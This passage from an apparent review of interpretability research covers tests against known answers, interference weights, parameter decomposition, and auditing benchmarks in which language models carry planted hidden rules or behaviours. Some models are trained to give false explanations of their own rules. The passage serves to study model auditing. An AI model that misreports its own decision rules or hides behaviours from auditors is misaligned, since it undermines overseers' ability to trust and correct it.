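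The standard also reveals gaps in plausible descriptions. The account based on leave-one-out maxima describes a network that is wrong 1% of the time, but the trained network is wrong 4.7% of the time, so the account leaves out the source of most of the errors. Looser tests may not reveal such a gap. For example, the clock formula fitted a pizza network fairly well.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is used for. ARC wants to estimate the probability of rare, catastrophic outputs. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, observing it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total. The summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* therefore presents ARC's conjecture as a possible formal definition of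 mechanistic interpretability tied to practical value. That seems too narrow, since people also use explanations to debug or edit a network, and a partial account may be enough for that. But an explanation that can't be used to predict how often a network fails on ordinary inputs is a poor basis for ruling out rare failures.

ARC calls full understanding of these networks "practically a prerequisite" for fully understanding language models, which can easily do the same tasks. This doesn't quite follow, because a larger network might solve the same problem in a way that is easier to understand. The tidy hand-built solution takes 22 neurons and the trained network had 16, so training may have had to use each neuron for several purposes.

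## How far the findings hold in large models

A failure on a small model shows that a method doesn't always work, while a success shows only that it can work. The failure carries over to a large model only if its cause is also present there. Sometimes the cause is part of the method. Guided backpropagation, for example, discards negative values in every network, whether trained or random. Other causes are in the data, such as a suppressor variable, which misleads people who use gradients only if their data contains one. The cause can also be specific to the test model, which may be true of the very small gradients in the InterpBench transformers.

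### Interference weights

When a layer stores features in superposition, the connections between features overlap too. In the toy network that stores five features as a pentagon, multiplying the two weight matrices gives a direct connection, or virtual weight, from every feature to every output. The network's task is to copy each feature to its own output, which requires only five of these 25 weights. The other 20, each either 0.31 or −0.81, make the features interfere with each other's outputs.

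Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the unwanted connections interference weights. Researchers can identify them by comparing the virtual weights with those of an uncompressed network, or by deleting each weight and checking whether the loss rises. In a network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, a second training run from a different random start reproduced the real weights but not the interference. In a more complicated network with 128 features and 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them.

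Olah and colleagues chose the toy networks' settings to make them resemble a one-layer language model the team had studied earlier, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the findings hold beyond toy networks. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) ran a better test in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* by deleting virtual weights in a transformer trained on real text. Both teams work at the AI company Anthropic.

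The transformer has one layer and 2.9 million weights. Turner and colleagues replaced its feed-forward layer with a transcoder and multiplied out the matrices, which gave about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and output scores. They call a weight helpful if deleting it raises the loss, and harmful if deleting it lowers the loss. A second measure, effectiveness, estimates how much the weight changes the output probabilities, for better or worse:

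effectiveness = ½ × average of Var(a)

Here a is the list of what the weight adds to each token's score, and each token counts toward the variance in proportion to its probability. Adding 2 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.3 gives ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 × 2² = 0.42. Adding 4 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.0001 gives only 0.0008, so a large weight can have almost no effect.

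The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model has to complete with "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Other parts of the network override its effect, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

Helpful and harmful weights turned up at every size, as they had in the more complicated toy network. Some large weights did make sense. For example, a latent for Chinese text had its largest weights on the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Effectiveness was a better guide than size, and in each family of weights, the most effective helpful weight exceeded every harmful one by a factor of at least ten. Deleting the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, which means the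 model gave the correct token about 1% less probability on average.

This did not make the network readable. Nearly half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average. Deleting 85% of the virtual weights still leaves about 50 million, 17 times the number of weights in the original transformer. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and latents are the wrong units, and that better units would leave fewer connections to read.

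The prediction from the toy networks therefore held in a trained transformer, though a tiny one. The condition behind it, having more tokens in the vocabulary than dimensions in the token vectors, is easy to check in larger models, and language models generally meet it by a wide margin. The tiny transformer has 4,096 tokens and 256 dimensions. Interference between tokens is therefore likely in large models too, but nobody has measured how much of it there is. Ameisen and colleagues had found many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused over millions of tokens, but they did not show that these were interference. Measuring helpfulness directly takes a lot of data. Even in the tiny model, Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens to estimate it for 1,111 weights.

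### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition splits up a network's weights, whereas sparse autoencoders split up its activations. The components add up to the original weights, but only a few of them matter for any one input. For the toy network that stores two features in one dimension with W = (1, −1), the natural components are (1, 0) and (0, −1). When only the first feature is active, deleting the second component leaves the output unchanged.

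Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* and tested it on toy networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. Their algorithm uses gradients to pick the most important components for each input, then trains those components to reproduce the network's output. On toy models of superposition with 5 and 40 features, it found one component per feature. The components' directions were almost exactly right, with cosine similarities above 0.99, but their magnitudes were about 11% and 7% too small, respectively.

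In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced the gradients with small networks that predict which components an input needs. Training scales down the other components by random amounts and penalises any change in the output. On the same two toy models, the sizes were accurate to within about 1%. The new method also worked on two harder toy networks that the old one could not handle.

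The two methods gave different results for another test network, which has 50 ReLU units and has to compute xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 inputs. Braun and colleagues had found about 100 mechanisms in its output weights, roughly one per input. The newer method found a single mechanism involving all 50 units. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey say they were unsure which result to expect, and they now attribute the earlier result to a badly chosen setting. They may well be right, but the output weights then can't serve as a test of the newer method, because the expected answer came from that method.

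*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) raises a further problem with this network. Its apparent ability to do the work of 100 units with only 50 depended on an unintended extra term in the training task. The term arose because the network represents its inputs by random directions that are not quite at right angles, so a little of each input leaks into the outputs for the others. The network's advantage grew with the size of the term and vanished without it, which means its builders had misunderstood what it was computing.

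Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended the method to transformers. In a two-layer model that looks up what followed an earlier token, it recovered the two expected steps. They also decomposed GPT-2 Small, but only on two sentences about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. Removing one or two of the directions they found made the model much less likely to name the right sport. They note that ground truth is difficult to establish even for toy transformers.

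*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed all of a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, except the matrices that convert tokens to and from vectors. The method found about 10,000 components in use, with an average of 205 needed per token. The table shows how well these components reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of its original training compute that the model had used when it reached the same loss.

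| Components kept | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones scaled down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Each scaled by its estimated importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The short explanation gives a loss of 2.99, compared with 2.71 for the fully trained model. The model had already reached 2.99 after 9% of its training, so the explanation misses most of what the model learned afterwards. At the same sparsity, transcoders did worse than the new method when each used its standard training objective. When the objectives were matched, the new method no longer had a clear lead.

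The weakness shows up most clearly when an adversary chooses which unimportant components to scale down. The adversary never scales down a component that the method rates as fully important, so the output of a perfect decomposition would not change. The output diverged from the original by 0.83 nats after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would diverge by at most 10.8 nats, so after 320 steps the altered model was far worse than random guessing.

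The adversarial test matters because a decomposition could reproduce the model's outputs without describing how the model computes them. Such a decomposition could have a separate component for each training input, built to give the right output for that input, plus one more to make the components sum correctly. Deleting every component except the one for the current input would leave the output correct. Keeping a few of the others would make the output wrong, so the test searches for the combination that causes the largest error.

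Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should survive every attack, because an adversary can add up interference from many inactive components. They say they don't know how much robustness is enough, and suggest asking which combinations of components a researcher would realistically delete. This seems reasonable for someone who wants to edit the model, and the loss of 2.84 under random deletions suggests that deleting most combinations does limited damage. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to rule out unexpected behaviour, because a simple search finds combinations whose deletion is harmful.

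The toy results therefore carried over only partly. Grouping the components was also easy in the toy networks, because their builders already knew which ones belonged together. In the language model, a clustering algorithm has to group them, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they have not tuned it carefully.

### Language models with a planted decision rule

Another approach is to plant a known rule in an ordinary language model. For *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) made 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights. Each version answers yes or no to a description with ten named fields, such as the details of a car. A hidden decision tree that uses one to four of the fields determines the right answer, and each version agreed with its tree on more than 95% of validation examples.

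An auditor might discover such a rule by asking the model, and then credit the interpretability tool. To separate the tool's contribution from the model's own explanations, the researchers trained a third of the models to explain their true rule and another third to give a false explanation that names only irrelevant fields. The rest had no training in explanation. A language model, GPT-5.1, received ten inputs with the audited model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool, and wrote down its guess at the rule. Another model, GPT-4.1, applied that guess to the other 90 inputs. The table gives the percentage of answers it predicted correctly.

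| Extra information | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing with transcoders | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching is related to the gradient and uses rules from relevance propagation. When the model's explanations of itself were truthful, asking it worked better than any tool. Otherwise, the two gradient-based methods added roughly 3 to 5 percentage points over the ten answers alone, and the other tools gave no reliable benefit. The gradient-based methods helped more with finding the right fields than the thresholds. On models with no training in explanation, relevance patching raised the F1 score for naming the fields from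 62% to 78%.

The gain looks smaller when compared with a method that doesn't use the model's internals. A simple program searched for decision trees that fit the ten answers and used their votes to predict the answer for each new input. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 in the three columns, about as well as the plain gradient. However, its design relied on knowing that the rule was a tree, which an auditor of an ordinary model wouldn't know.

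Zhong and colleagues also found that whether a field was in the rule explained an extra 56% of the variance in relevance-patching scores and 19% in gradient scores, but only about 2% or less in scores from the other methods they analysed. One of those methods, the logit lens, reads intermediate activations as if they were the final output, and its scores depended mostly on which field was being scored.

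Gradients did best here, although they misled on many small models. *Pando* tests which fields the model's answer depends on, and gradients are meant to measure that dependence. The criticism based on suppressor variables, which concerns association with a target, doesn't apply here because the tree generates the answers without noise, leaving nothing for a suppressor to cancel.

The leakage that Shah and colleagues found would not do much damage either. Every path through the tree tests all of the rule's fields, so a gradient that marks a field because it matters on other inputs is still marking a correct field. A rule that used different fields for different inputs would be a harder test.

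The task looks unfavourable to gradient methods in one respect. A decision tree's output is constant almost everywhere, because a tiny change to a number rarely crosses a threshold, so the gradient of a perfect tree would be zero almost everywhere. The fine-tuned models must follow their trees more smoothly, with output scores that vary even where the answer doesn't. Other models might not do the same.

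Zhong and colleagues treat the failures as a lower bound on the difficulty of real audits because they consider the setting simple and favourable. It may be unfavourable to sparse autoencoders and transcoders in one respect. The experiment used ones that other researchers had trained on Gemma before the rules existed, so they may lack latents for whatever the fine-tuning added. An auditor could avoid this problem by training new ones on the model under investigation.

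### The same behaviour, built in different ways

Zhong and colleagues planted all their rules with much the same fine-tuning procedure, and this choice matters a great deal. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless behaviours in two small language models: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the models showed a given behaviour about equally often. In most cases the rate was within six percentage points of a reference model's.

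The models were still not equally easy to interpret. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Using it, an investigator who didn't know the behaviour identified it 41.1% of the time in models that had learned it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. Of the directly trained models, the hardest to interpret usually included those that learned the behaviour during their original preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. Unwanted behaviours probably arise in practice more like this than by being added at the end of training.

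Other choices had less predictable effects. Mixing unrelated text into the training data made the behaviour easier to find in two of eight comparisons, harder in two and about the same in four. Changing the base model sometimes changed which training method gave the most interpretable result. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the gaps.

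Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual fine-tuning examples are written in an unnatural style, which leaves a trace that the tools detect. A model trained on another model's ordinary answers wouldn't have this trace. If they are right, some earlier successes may have come from detecting the training method rather than the behaviour.

The same concern applies to any constructed test case. Lindner and colleagues gave a similar warning that methods might exploit the regularity of compiled models. A method's score may partly measure how well the method suits the procedure used to build the test case. The result also weakens arguments that planted behaviours must be easier to find than natural ones, since the difficulty depends on how they were planted. Szablewski and colleagues recommend constructing each behaviour in several ways and matching how often the models show it. The evidence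 so far comes from models with about a billion weights, and the team wants to see it repeated on larger models and with behaviours that matter for safety.

### Whether to keep working on small models

Olah and colleagues, who study interference weights, want more work on toy networks. They argue that the principled definitions take too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model, so researchers should use toy networks to find out which simpler substitutes work. They propose then checking those substitutes on a small number of weights in large models. This plan is sensible because it doesn't assume that a ranking of methods on toy networks will hold elsewhere. Turner and colleagues chose a tiny transformer for a similar reason, so that they could use the most accurate measurements available. They would now rather look for better units than refine the measurements further.

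Bushnaq and colleagues want to scale up, but they think important work remains at the present size, since they have studied only a few of their model's behaviours. ARC makes the strongest demand, that researchers fully understand tiny networks first. Zhong and colleagues are more interested in whether a tool improves predictions about a model's behaviour, and they want to extend their benchmark to larger models. They expect failures on it to be more informative than successes.

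*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) gives tests against known answers a smaller role. Its five-tier scheme includes them in the fourth tier, which also requires trials on at least dozens of varied tasks. Sanchez and Yu complain that researchers often validate interpretability methods on a handful of very specific examples. The top tier requires someone to act on an explanation and confirm that the expected result follows.

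Their model case is a method for finding interactions between genes, whose proposed interactions biologists can test in the laboratory. Researchers can test proposals about language models more quickly, by editing the weights and running the model again. Bushnaq and colleagues did this on a small scale when they changed a single component by hand to alter which emoticons their model predicts.
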